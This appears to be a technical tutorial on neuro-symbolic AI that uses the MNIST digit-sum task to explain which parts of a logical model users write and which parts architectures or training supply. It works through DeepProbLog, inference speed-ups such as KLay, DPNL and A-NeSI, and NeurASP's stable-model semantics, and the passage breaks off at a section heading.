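# Where the logic sits in neuro-symbolic systems: rules written by the user, connectives built into neurons, and rules learned by training

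## The parts of a logical model and who can fix each

A neuro-symbolic system combines a trained neural network with explicit logical reasoning over symbols. The network handles raw inputs such as photographs or sensor readings, where nobody can write down exact rules for tasks like recognizing a handwritten 7. The logic covers knowledge that people can write down, such as how to add two numbers or when a car has to stop. Researchers hope that this written knowledge will reduce what the network has to learn from data and help it with unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) presents both benefits as hypotheses, with some encouraging results in structured tasks.

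*Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) lists 26 neuro-symbolic systems and describes them as an "alphabet soup" without an accepted formal definition. A logical model has several parts, and a person may supply some of them while training supplies the rest, so most real systems can't be sorted simply by whether a person wrote the logic or training produced it.

### Two images and their sum

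A small task from *DeepProbLog* (2018), the paper that introduced the system of that name, shows the parts of a logical model. Researchers have reused the task ever since. Each input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the only label is the sum of the two digits. For example, images of a 3 and a 5 come with the label 8, and neither image has a label for its own digit. A neural network takes one image at a time and returns ten scores that add up to 1, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

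The sum is the task label, the final answer that training has to match. The digit is a concept, a symbol that the network predicts from the raw input as a step toward that answer. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in a longer account of DeepProbLog, stress that the digit classifier is not trained separately. It learns digits only because they help to get the sums right.

Logic needs a few terms of its own. A predicate is a named property or relation, and the task needs two: *digit*, which relates an image to a number, and *addition*, which relates two images to a number. A predicate applied to particular arguments is an atom. The atom digit(image1, 3) states that the first image shows a 3, and it can be true or false. The network supplies a probability for each digit atom, which makes *digit* a neural predicate. Connectives (and, or, not, implies) join atoms into formulas, and a rule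 is a formula of the form "head holds if body holds". One rule is enough here:

addition(X, Y, Z) holds if digit(X, A) holds and digit(Y, B) holds and Z = A + B.

The capital letters are variables, and replacing them with particular images and numbers is called instantiation. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) count 1,900 instances for a single pair of images, because there are ten values for A, ten for B and nineteen possible sums. A method that works backwards from the question needs only one instance for the sum 0 and five for the sum 4. Much of the literature calls this step "grounding", which is easily confused with symbol grounding, a different concept.

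Symbol grounding is the link between a symbol and the things it stands for. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared a purely symbolic system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. The addition rule likewise relates the symbol 3 only to other symbols, such as 5 and 8. Only the network connects the symbol 3 to pictures of threes.

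Suppose the network gives the first image a score of 0.8 for 3 and 0.2 for 8, and the second image 0.7 for 5 and 0.3 for 0. The sum is 8 if the digits are 3 and 5, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 8 and 0, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The label 8 has a total probability of 0.62, and training adjusts the network to increase it. Both readings of the images count toward that total, including the wrong one, so training needs many other pairs with other sums to separate them.

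### Six parts, three ways to fix each

That calculation requires six parts: the vocabulary of predicates, the symbol grounding, the truth functions of the connectives, the formula structure, the rule weights, and the inference semantics. A user can write a part for the task at hand, the architecture can fix it regardless of the data, or the system can learn it during training.

In the digit task, the user writes the vocabulary. DeepProbLog's program uses a predicate for one image and one digit, which gives 20 digit atoms for a pair of images. *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024) uses a predicate that covers both images, which gives 100 atoms, one per pair of digits, plus 19 for the sums. In both versions, the user also assumes that there are exactly two objects, each in its own image. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) drops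 that assumption. Its system has to work out how many objects a picture contains, where they are and what they are, with only the task label as supervision.

An architecture can impose part of the vocabulary by supplying a stock of unnamed predicates. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić et al., 2021) describes one such system, the Neural Theorem Prover, whose placeholder predicates acquire a meaning in training. When a learner creates concepts that the problem's initial language lacks, this is called predicate invention. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) applies it to robots. A language model proposes how the robot's actions should affect each candidate predicate, and those proposals supervise the training of neural classifiers on low-level data. An invented predicate may have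 a sensible name and still not correspond to anything real. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that formal verification can show that a predicate is consistent with stated premises, but not that it corresponds to a real regularity in nature.

A person can fix the symbol grounding directly by labelling concepts, here by marking every image with its digit. The architecture also fixes part of it. Running the same network on both images guarantees that a shape read as 3 on the left is also read as 3 on the right, and because the ten digit scores must add up to 1, a higher score for one digit leaves less for the others. In the digit-sum task, training on the sums fixes the rest, but weaker supervision can fail completely. Marra, Genevès and colleagues describe a version with three images where the only requirement is that the first two predicted digits add up to the third. A network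 that answers 0 for every image always meets this requirement. This is a simple case of a reasoning shortcut, where the network satisfies the logic but its symbols have the wrong meanings.

A truth function is the function that a connective applies to the truth values of its inputs. If the only values are true and false, "and" has one possible truth function. Neural networks also produce values in between, and several functions can then serve as "and". For inputs of 0.8 and 0.7, the product gives 0.56. The Łukasiewicz function, max(0, x + y − 1), gives 0.5, and the Gödel function, which takes the smaller input, gives 0.7. All three agree with ordinary "and" when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. A user can choose which function to use. In *Logical Neural Networks* (2020), the architecture mostly determines the function. The network matches a set of formulas one to one, and constraints force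 each neuron's activation function to behave as the truth function of its connective. Within such constraints, *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (2021) gives "and" two trainable weights and a trainable bias, so training can adjust the function without turning it into a different connective.

Logic gate networks also leave the choice of logical operation to training. Each gate takes two inputs, and there are sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, since each of the four input combinations can map to true or false. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) explains that during training a gate holds a probability for each function and outputs a weighted mixture of all sixteen. After training, it keeps only the most probable function, which may be "and", "or" or one with no common name. The original design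 connects the gates at random and keeps those connections fixed, so training chooses only the functions. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a later version that also learns the connections.

The formula structure is which atoms occur in which rules and how connectives join them. In the digit task the user writes it in one line. Learning it from examples is much harder. The 2021 survey by Marra and colleagues classes structure learning as an NP-complete search, a kind of problem with no known fast general method, whereas tuning the numbers in a fixed set of rules can be done by ordinary curve fitting. With N predicates there are N to the power l ways to fill a rule of length l, so ten predicates and a length of four give 10,000 candidates before variables are assigned. Designers shrink the search with rule templates, which are user-supplied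 patterns that limit the rules a learner can consider, or with a program sketch, in which the user writes almost the whole program and leaves holes for training to fill. With either method, the user still supplies much of the logic, even in a system that learns its rules.

The digit-sum rule needs no weight because addition has no exceptions, but most knowledge about the world does. Markov logic, an older way of joining logic to probability, attaches a weight to each rule. In a textbook example, "a person influenced by a smoker smokes" has weight 2.0 and "a person under stress smokes" has weight 0.5. Other things being equal, each additional instance of the first rule that holds makes a state of affairs about 7.4 times as probable (e to the power 2), and each instance of the second about 1.6 times. An infinite weight makes a rule a strict requirement. The user can set the weights or training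 can fit them, but some architectures don't allow weights on rules. Probabilistic logic programs in the style of ProbLog, the language underneath DeepProbLog, attach probabilities to facts and treat the rules as certain.

A learner can also use weights to choose a model's structure. It can list every rule that fits a template, train a weight for each, and treat those with tiny weights as rejected. According to the survey, the rejected rules remain in the model, and if there are many of them, their small contributions can add up to a substantial effect on the answer.

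The inference semantics defines what follows from a set of rules, and with what probability or degree of truth. Take the statement "a or b". Classical logic admits three situations: a alone, b alone, or both. In answer set programming, a family of logic languages, the usual encoding admits only the first two. For the digits, the larger choice is between probability and fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. The same rule and the same network scores as before give four different values for "the sum is 8":

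| Way of combining the scores | Value for "the sum is 8" |
|---|---|
| Probability over possible digit pairs | 0.62 |
| Fuzzy logic, product functions | 0.59 |
| Fuzzy logic, Łukasiewicz functions | 0.50 |
| Fuzzy logic, Gödel functions | 0.70 |

The first two rows both multiply 0.8 by 0.7 and 0.2 by 0.3, but they compute "or" differently. The probability calculation adds 0.56 and 0.06 because one image cannot be both a 3 and an 8. The fuzzy "or" also subtracts a small overlap, even though the two cases can never occur together. In general, according to Derkinderen and colleagues, probabilistic logic adds a layer on top of ordinary true-or-false logic, while fuzzy logic replaces it.

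The architecture mostly fixes the inference semantics, so users choose the semantics when they choose a system. Training can also shape this part. De Smet and De Raedt classify a few systems as having a "neural" semantics, in which networks compute the meaning of a formula, and they concede that this reopens the debate about what makes a system symbolic.

"Hand-specified or learned" is therefore six questions, and their answers are surprisingly independent. On the digit task, DeepProbLog learns its symbol grounding, but the user writes its formula structure. The original logic gate networks learn their truth functions, but their wiring is random and stays fixed during training. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places systems on a learning spectrum that runs from predefined knowledge, through knowledge-guided learning, to learning the reasoning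 mechanisms themselves. The spectrum gives a useful first impression, but mixed cases like these are hard to place on a single scale.

### Rules and constraints

The same formula can serve as a rule or as a constraint. Derkinderen and colleagues illustrate this with an alarm that should sound when there is a burglary or an earthquake, given a video stream and a seismic sensor. When the formula is a rule, it defines the alarm. Networks estimate the probability of a burglary and of an earthquake, and the logic derives the alarm from the two. When the formula is a constraint, it rules out some assignments of true and false. A third network then predicts the alarm directly, and a penalty during training discourages predictions that violate the constraint.

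"Alarm if burglary" means different things as a rule in a logic program and as a constraint. In a logic program, the alarm is false when no rule derives it. As a constraint, the sentence is satisfied whenever there is no burglary, whether or not the alarm is ringing. The constraint version in the example therefore needs "if and only if", while the program needs only two "if" rules.

Rules tend to end up in the structure of the computation and constraints in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. For the digits, the rule reading computes the sum from the predicted digits, so the two can never disagree, although both may be wrong. Under the constraint reading, one network could predict the digits and another the sum, and after training the second could still answer 9 for a 3 and a 5. The rule reading also lets a user change the knowledge later, for example by replacing the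 plus sign to get products of digits while keeping the trained network. Constraints make the system faster to use, because the logic is needed only during training.

A formula can give a network the same training signal whether it is used as a constraint or as a rule. Semantic Loss, a constraint method, penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability that its outputs satisfy the formula. With the constraint "the two digits add up to 8" and the scores above, the penalty is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. A system that reads the formula as a rule and maximises the log-probability of the label 8 minimises the same number. The difference is whether the formula is still part of the system after training. Constraints can also be kept, however. Marra, Genevès and colleagues describe decision layers that check outputs against a formal specification while the system runs, and repair or reject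 those that fail.

### A logic function times a belief function

De Smet and De Raedt propose one definition to cover all of this. An interpretation, written ω, assigns a value to every atom. Neuro-symbolic inference on a formula φ is then the integral

$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \int_\Omega l(\varphi,\omega)\; b_\theta(\varphi,\omega)\; dm(\omega).$$

The logic function *l* is nonzero for interpretations in which the formula has the desired truth value and zero for the others. The belief function *b* assigns a weight to each interpretation, and its parameters θ are usually those of a neural network. The measure *m* determines how to integrate over the set Ω of interpretations. When Ω is finite, the integral is an ordinary sum.

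In the digit task, 100 interpretations give each image exactly one digit. For the formula "the sum is 8", the logic function equals 1 on the nine pairs that add up to 8 and 0 on the other 91. The belief function multiplies the two network scores for each pair, and summing the products over those nine pairs gives 0.62 again. Many fuzzy systems fit the same form as a degenerate case. Their belief function puts all its weight on the single interpretation made of the network's own scores, so the integral returns the formula's degree of truth there.

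Most of the six parts belong to either the logic function or the belief function. The formula structure, the truth functions and most of the inference semantics belong to the logic function, though the inference semantics also depends on the choice of what to sum over. Symbol grounding belongs to the belief function, because the network's parameters determine which images count as threes. Both functions depend on the vocabulary, which determines which interpretations exist. Rule weights are harder to place. In systems descended from Markov logic, the weights enter the belief function along with their rules, so the formula structure shapes both functions.

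Derkinderen and colleagues build on the definition but find it too rigid in places. They see the two functions, which take the same inputs, as two cases of labelling formulas with values. Some tasks also need several nested summations, but the definition allows only one. The definition also treats both functions as black boxes, and summing over every interpretation is generally infeasible. Ten images allow ten billion combinations of digits, so a practical system has to exploit the structure inside the formula.

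De Smet and De Raedt define inference and deliberately leave learning open, which is the larger gap for the question of who supplies the logic. A system whose user wrote the addition rule and a system that learned the same rule from examples have the same logic function, so the definition does not distinguish them. DeepProbLog and the other systems below therefore need a second description alongside the integral, one that records for each of the six parts whether a user wrote it, the architecture imposed it or training found it.

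## Rules written by the user: DeepProbLog

In DeepProbLog, the user writes the rules, and ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language based on Prolog, determines what follows from them. Training mostly teaches the neural networks to recognize the symbols in pictures. Manhaeve and colleagues wanted the smallest extension that would let ProbLog use neural networks, so they added only the neural predicate, which takes its probabilities from a network's outputs. A DeepProbLog program therefore means the same as the ProbLog program with those probabilities written in by hand.

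### Possible worlds

A ProbLog program consists of probabilistic facts and rules. This one is a version of the burglar alarm:

```
0.1 :: burglary.
0.2 :: earthquake.
0.4 :: hears(john).
0.5 :: hears(mary).
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". Each fact is an independent random event, so a burglary happens with probability 0.1 whether or not there is an earthquake. The rules are deterministic.

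Four facts that can each be true or false give sixteen combinations. Each combination, together with everything the rules derive from it, is a possible world. In one world, there is a burglary but no earthquake, and Mary hears the alarm but John does not. The rules add the alarm and Mary's call, and the world's probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024. The probability of a query, a statement the user asks about, is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. This definition is called the distribution semantics. Mary calls in six of the sixteen worlds, and their probabilities add up to 0.14.

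In DeepProbLog, only the basic random choices are independent, and the rules can link whatever they derive from those choices. For example, John calls with probability 0.11, but this rises to 0.40 if Mary has called, because the alarm must then have gone off. Marra and colleagues mention this because many people think neuro-symbolic systems have to treat all their concepts as independent. The independence assumption does restrict the model when a user gives every concept its own separate network prediction, as in the digit task.

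ProbLog also has a notation for choices with more than two outcomes, such as an earthquake that is absent (0.4), mild (0.4) or severe (0.2). Exactly one of the three is true in each world. A digit is the same kind of choice, with ten outcomes.

### The addition program

The whole program for the digit task takes two lines:

```
nn(m_digit, [Image], Digit, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, Digit).
addition(Image1, Image2, Sum) :- digit(Image1, A), digit(Image2, B), Sum is A+B.
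```

The top line declares the neural predicate. "nn" marks it as neural, "m_digit" names the network, "Image" stands for the input image, and the list contains the ten possible values of "Digit". For a particular image, the line becomes a choice among those values, with the network's ten scores as their probabilities. The bottom line is the addition rule, in which "is" performs ordinary arithmetic. The rule uses *digit* twice, so both images go through the same network.

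The user writes two of the six parts of the logic, the vocabulary (including the list of possible digits) and the formula structure. ProbLog has no rule weights to set, and it fixes the inference semantics and the truth functions, which are the ordinary true-or-false ones within each world. The system learns the symbol grounding during training.

### One training step

In a smaller version of the task with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, a pair of images has the label 3. The network gives image A the scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the three digits, and image B the scores 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

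Training starts from the query "the sum of A and B is 3", which should be true. ProbLog searches backwards from the query and finds two proofs: A is 1 and B is 2, or A is 2 and B is 1. Neither proof contains a 0, so ProbLog discards the instances of the rule that do.

Joining the proofs with "or" gives a formula. A model of the formula is an assignment of true and false to the digit atoms that satisfies it, and the weight of a model is the product of the probabilities of its choices. Weighted model counting adds up the weights of all the models:

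P(sum = 3) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.46

The two proofs here can't both hold, so their probabilities can be added. But proofs often overlap. In the alarm program, 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 overstates the probability of an alarm, because a burglary and an earthquake can happen in the same world. ProbLog therefore rewrites the formula so that its alternatives exclude one another, for example as "a burglary, or an earthquake without a burglary", which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. This rewriting, called knowledge compilation, also ensures that the two sides of an "and" share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied. ProbLog then replaces each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication, producing an arithmetic circuit, a network of sums and products with the scores as its inputs.

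The same circuit produces the gradient. Each node carries its probability together with the derivatives of that probability with respect to the scores. Plus nodes add the derivatives, and times nodes apply the product rule from calculus. For the example, the derivatives of 0.46 are:

| Reading | Score | Derivative | Probability once the sum is known to be 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
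| A is 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| A is 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| B is 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B is 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| B is 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.91 |

The derivative for "A is 1" is 0.6 because that reading produces a 3 only if B is 2, and "B is 2" has a score of 0.6. The loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78, so training divides each derivative by 0.46 and sends the results through the network by ordinary backpropagation.

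The update lowers the score for "A is 2" even though its derivative is positive, because the three scores must add up to 1 and the pull towards "A is 1" is stronger. The last column shows the net effect more directly. It gives the posterior, which is the probability of each reading given the scores and the label. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) prove in *EM-NeSy* that using the posterior as the network's target gives exactly the same gradient as differentiating through the circuit. The network is therefore trained to treat image A as not a 0, very probably a 1 and possibly a 2.

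The label and the rule establish only the "not a 0", while the preference for 1 over 2 comes from the network's own scores. If image A shows a 2 and image B a 1, this step pushes the network in the wrong direction.

### The rule has no derivative

This procedure takes derivatives with respect to the scores. It never differentiates the addition rule, which has no derivative because digits are whole numbers. For any rule, the probability of the label is a sum of products of scores, and the rule only determines which products to include. Marra and colleagues nevertheless find that people often believe the symbolic part must be differentiable.

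The user's rule can be any deterministic function of the concepts, as long as each concept has finitely many values. In *DPNL*, Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) trained a network through a fixed decision tree that maps a leaf's margin, shape and texture to one of 11 plant species. The network saw no labels for these features during training, and the system identified the species correctly in 81% of test images.

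DeepProbLog differentiates its circuit. Seibt and colleagues also remove the need for this, because their method needs only the posterior, which can come from any reasoning program able to compute or estimate it. For instance, a program could draw pairs of digits at random according to the scores and keep those that add up to 3. However, an estimated posterior changes the gradient, so the equivalence holds only when the posterior is exact.

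### The addition experiments

The results date from 2018 and 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network, a standard image classifier, that predicted the sum directly. The table gives the percentage of sums each system got right on test images.

| Task and number of training examples | DeepProbLog | Convolutional network |
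|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, 30,000 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 | 92.2 | 78.3 |
| One-digit numbers, 300 | 67.2 | 23.6 |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 | 95.2 | 60.9 |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 | 87.2 | 1.3 |
| Two-digit numbers, 150 | 72.7 | 0.8 |

The gap between DeepProbLog and the convolutional network is widest when data are scarce. But with 300 examples, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 25 percentage points). The convolutional network had to learn both digits and addition, while DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition. The gap therefore shows how much the written rule helped on this task, not that DeepProbLog learns better from the same information.

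Manhaeve and colleagues also reused the digit network from the one-digit task in the two-digit program without further training. The combined system got 93.4% of the sums right, close to the result of training on two-digit numbers from the start. Only the program changed, because it now had to turn a list of digits into a number.

### Slots inside a written program

DeepProbLog can also train incomplete programs, called sketches, with a neural predicate in each hole. Manhaeve and colleagues took three sketching tasks from differentiable Forth, an earlier system that fills holes in Forth programs.

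The hand-written rules for sorting specified bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, but left open when to swap two neighbours. The rules for addition specified the school method of working from right to left, but a network had to learn to produce the result digit and the carry from two digits and the previous carry. Both tasks start from numbers, not images. The third task used short word problems, each with three numbers. Networks read the text and chose an order for the numbers, an operation, whether to swap the intermediate result with the remaining number, and a second operation, which makes 6 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 192 possible calculations.

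DeepProbLog and differentiable Forth both added numbers without error, even 64-digit numbers after training on two-digit ones. After training on lists of four numbers, differentiable Forth correctly sorted 49% of lists of eight and 21% of lists of 64, whereas DeepProbLog correctly sorted all the lists of both lengths at every training length up to six. The sorting test set held only 32 lists, and the figures for differentiable Forth came from its own paper. Both systems solved about 96% of the word problems.

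The user of a sketch still decides where the hole is, what inputs it takes and which values it can output. In bubble sort, the network only has to learn to swap two neighbours when the left one is larger. Training produces network weights that behave like the missing definition but cannot be read as a rule.

Training can also change the probabilities of facts. For example, "t(0.2) :: noisy" gives the fact "noisy" a starting probability of 0.2. Manhaeve and colleagues used this in a version of the digit task where they replaced some labels with random sums. Their program had one rule for noisy examples, where any sum from 0 to 18 is equally likely, and the usual rule for the others. With 80% of the labels replaced, this program reached 73% accuracy on clean test data, against 46% for the plain addition program and 9% for the convolutional network. It also estimated the share of bad labels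 at 0.803. With 20% replaced, the extra rule made almost no difference.

In DeepProbLog, the user writes the rules but can put a learnable fact in the body of a rule, so that the rule holds with a learned probability. This is the closest DeepProbLog comes to learning a rule weight. In a simplified poker game, training had to estimate how often each rank turns up as an unlabelled card while also learning to recognise the visible cards. Six of ten runs recovered the frequencies to within about 0.005. In the other four, the network mixed up the card ranks, for example by reading queens as aces, so the accuracy of a learned probability depends on whether the network maps images to the right symbols.

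### The cost of exact inference

Compiling the circuit takes longer than using it. In the one-digit task, instantiation and compilation took 0.01 seconds per example, and evaluating the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. In the poker task, these steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. The circuit depends on the program and the label but not on the images, so DeepProbLog compiles it once for each label and stores it. One-digit addition therefore needs only 19 circuits.

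Storing circuits doesn't help when a single circuit is too big. There are 6 ways to reach 13 with two one-digit numbers and 64 ways to reach 135 with two two-digit numbers, and van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues point out in *A-NeSI* (2022) that each further digit multiplies the options by ten. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in the class NP, and no known method does it quickly in every case. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves several intractability results for computing the gradient, but also proves that estimating it becomes tractable as training proceeds.

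Addition is easier than these counts suggest. A program could add the columns from right to left, keeping only the probability of a carry, and do about the same amount of work for each extra digit. The computation a written rule requires therefore depends partly on how the user writes it and how much of its structure the inference method can exploit. Researchers have tried to reduce this computation in three different ways.

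#### Faster circuits

Arithmetic circuits are poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs) because their connections are sparse and irregular. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) sorts the nodes into layers that each depend only on the one before, so the GPU can compute a whole layer at once. Using these circuits in DeepProbLog cut one pass through the one-digit training data from 242 seconds to 1.3. The same method took 2.1 seconds on an ordinary processor, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the GPU. It comes partly from processing many examples together.

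The answers remain exact, but the circuits still have to be compiled, and they grow quickly with the number of digits. The circuits for one-digit addition have 776 nodes in total. Maene and colleagues needed 12,660 nodes for two-digit numbers and just over a million for three-digit numbers.

#### Search instead of compilation

DPNL assigns values to the concepts one at a time instead of building the full set of proofs. After each assignment, it calls an oracle, a procedure that checks whether the values chosen so far already guarantee the label or rule it out. It searches further only if they do neither.

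In the small example, suppose the search first sets A to 0. The sum can then be at most 2, so the oracle can reject this branch without considering B, and the probability of a 3 can be at most 0.9. Setting A to 1 doesn't settle whether the sum is 3, so the search tries each value of B. B = 2 succeeds and adds 0.42 to the lower bound, while the other two values fail and take 0.28 off the upper bound. The probability must now lie between 0.42 and 0.62. The search can stop there with a guaranteed interval, or examine the case where A is 2 and get exactly 0.46.

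Any program that computes the label can serve as a basic oracle. It runs on the choices made so far, and if it needs a concept that has no value yet, the case is undecided. A better oracle rejects more branches but may take longer to run. Valentin and colleagues trained with exact inference on four-digit numbers, while DeepProbLog had timed out at three digits. Reasoning took 6.1 seconds per example with exact inference and 0.27 seconds when they cut the search short, and accuracy was about 83% either way. At eight digits, the exact search also timed out. The shortened search finished with an average accuracy of 72% and a standard deviation of 26 points across runs.

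#### A network that imitates the inference

A-NeSI replaces the calculation with a second neural network that learns to predict the sum from the digit scores. A-NeSI generates the training data for this network by inventing digit scores, drawing digits according to those scores, and applying the user's rule to get the sum. The second network is differentiable, so the gradient for the digit network can pass through it, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of digits.

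van Krieken and colleagues trained it on sums of two 15-digit numbers. When the user's rule added up the most likely digits, the result was right 76% of the time, which is about what a digit classifier with 99% accuracy would achieve over thirty images. When the second network had to predict the sum by itself, accuracy fell to between 55% and 62%, so its imitation of the rule was far from perfect. Errors of this kind bias the gradient. On a task of finding the cheapest path across a map from the game Warcraft, A-NeSI scored 95% on 12 × 12 grids and 17% on 30 × 30 grids, and van Krieken and colleagues blame the bias for the drop.

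Which of the two remedies is better depends on the amount of training. When Valentin and colleagues gave both systems the same short training on four-digit numbers, A-NeSI reached at best 66% accuracy and exact DPNL 83%. Van Krieken and colleagues had reached about 92% with A-NeSI after 100 passes through the data. At eight digits, A-NeSI reached about 70%, close to the shortened DPNL search, and its reasoning was more than fifty times faster, but it gives no interval that is certain to contain the true probability.

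## Written rules under two other logics: NeurASP and Scallop

NeurASP and Scallop divide the work much as DeepProbLog does, but NeurASP builds on answer set programming and Scallop on Datalog, a language for querying databases. The choice of system therefore also determines the inference semantics, so the same rules and scores can give different answers and gradients in different systems.

### Stable models

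Answer set programming suits problems with several solutions, such as timetables and puzzles. The user describes what a solution must look like, and a solver lists the sets of atoms that qualify. These sets are the program's stable models, or answer sets. The program below describes a coin toss that controls a lamp:

```
{heads; tails} = 1.
red  :- heads, not blue.
blue :- heads, not red.
```

The top line is a choice rule, which makes exactly one of the atoms in braces true. In the other two lines, "not" is default negation, so "not blue" holds when nothing in the program derives blue. After heads, the lamp is red unless something makes it blue, and blue unless something makes it red. After tails, it stays dark.

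The two colour rules refer to each other, so we need the definition of a stable model to interpret them. To test a candidate set of atoms, we use it to decide whether each "not" condition holds. We then delete every rule with a "not" condition that fails and remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The candidate is a stable model if these rules, together with the chosen side of the coin, derive exactly the atoms in the candidate.

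In the candidate {heads, red}, blue is absent, so the rule for red becomes "red if heads". Red is present, so the rule for blue disappears. Heads then gives red and nothing else, which matches the candidate. The set {heads} fails because both rules remain and derive red and blue, which it lacks. The set {heads, red, blue} fails because both rules disappear and nothing derives the colours. The program has three stable models: heads with red, heads with blue, and tails alone.

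A rule with an empty head is a constraint, and it removes stable models. Adding ":- not red." removes every stable model without red, so only the one with heads and red remains.

### One network output, several stable models

NeurASP dates from 2020. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *NeurASP*, treat a network's output as a choice rule with one option per possible value, and they use the scores as the probabilities of the options. In the lamp program, the network might look at a photograph of the coin and give heads a score of 0.6. That leaves open how to share the 0.6 between the two stable models that contain heads. NeurASP shares it equally:

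$$P(I) = \frac{1}{N(C)} \prod_{a \in C} P(a)$$

Here *I* is a stable model, *C* is the set of network choices it contains, and *N(C)* is the number of stable models containing the same choices. Heads allows red or blue, so each of the two models gets 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. Tails allows one model, which gets 0.4, and the three probabilities add up to 1. The definition requires every possible network output to allow at least one stable model, since otherwise that output's probability would not be assigned to any model.

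The equal split is an assumption the user never wrote down. If the user adds green as a third option, the probability of red falls from 0.3 to 0.2, although the network and the coin are unchanged. In DeepProbLog, each combination of basic facts leads to a single world, so the user would have to write a probability for each colour.

The split also affects training. Suppose a photograph is labelled "the lamp is not blue". NeurASP expresses the label as a constraint, called an observation, and adds up the probabilities of the stable models that satisfy it. Heads with red contributes 0.3 and tails 0.4, so the total is 0.7. Given this label, the probability of heads is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and training pushes the network's score for heads down from 0.6 towards that figure. With green in the program, the target would be 0.5. If the semantics only required some stable model to fit the label,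 both sides of the coin would qualify and the network would get no gradient.

In the digit task, each pair of digits has only one stable model, so the division has no effect. NeurASP gives the example from the previous section the same probability as DeepProbLog, 0.46.

### The learning rule

NeurASP's formula for the gradient looks different from DeepProbLog's. For the score of each reading of an image, it takes every stable model that fits the label and contains that reading, divides the model's probability by the score, and adds up the results. It then subtracts the same sum for models that fit the label but contain a different reading of the image, dividing each model's probability by the score of that other reading. Finally, it divides the difference by the total probability of the label.

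In the small example, image A has the scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the two stable models that give the sum 3 have probabilities 0.42 and 0.04. The derivatives of the log-probability for image A are:

| Reading | DeepProbLog | NeurASP |
|---|---|---|
| A is 0 | 0 | −1.74 |
| A is 1 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| A is 2 | 0.43 | −0.87 |

The NeurASP and DeepProbLog columns have opposite signs for "A is 2", but they train the network in the same direction. Each NeurASP value is twice the DeepProbLog value minus 1.74. The last layer of the network makes the three scores add up to 1, which cancels any amount subtracted equally from all three derivatives. The remaining doubling acts like a larger step size. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' results on digit sums, where the two systems had almost the same accuracy at every iteration.

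### Defaults, exceptions and preferences

Much everyday knowledge holds only unless there is evidence against it. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two photographs in which a network has labelled people and cars, and the program must work out which cars are toys. By default, an object is smaller than another if its class is normally smaller, so a person is smaller than a car. The exception is a car that is closer to the camera than a person but has a smaller bounding box. Such a car must be smaller than the person, so it is a toy. The cars in one photograph meet this condition. In the other, the cars also have smaller boxes than the people but are not closer to the camera, so the default applies and they count as real.

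This program uses two kinds of negation. Default negation holds when no rule derives an atom, and strong negation, written "~", holds when a rule derives that the atom is false. The default applies only if no rule derives that the person is not smaller. A DeepProbLog user can also write simple defaults with Prolog's "not", but has to represent explicit falsity with an extra predicate and avoid circular exceptions.

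Answer set programming also has built-in constructs for counting and for preferences. A weak constraint attaches a penalty to a condition instead of forbidding it, and the solver looks for the stable models with the lowest total penalty. NeurASP also accepts any propositional formula as a training label, whereas DeepProbLog learns from single atoms.

An experiment on shortest paths used several of these features. The network received a grid of 16 points and 24 edges, with eight edges removed at random, and had to mark the edges on the shortest path between two points. Yang and colleagues trained it on the labels alone and then with different sets of rules:

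| Rules used in training | Predictions that form a connected simple path | Predictions that match the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 22.4% |
| Simple path | 96.6% | 28.9% |
| Simple path, connected, fewest edges | 100% | 40.1% |
| The same, and no removed edges | 30.1% | 22.7% |

The rules shaped the training signal, but the network had to predict the path without a solver. Adding knowledge improved the results up to the third row. The last rule is correct and relevant, but adding it undid almost all of the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network could not generalise from it because the removed edges change from one example to the next.

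### The cost of listing stable models

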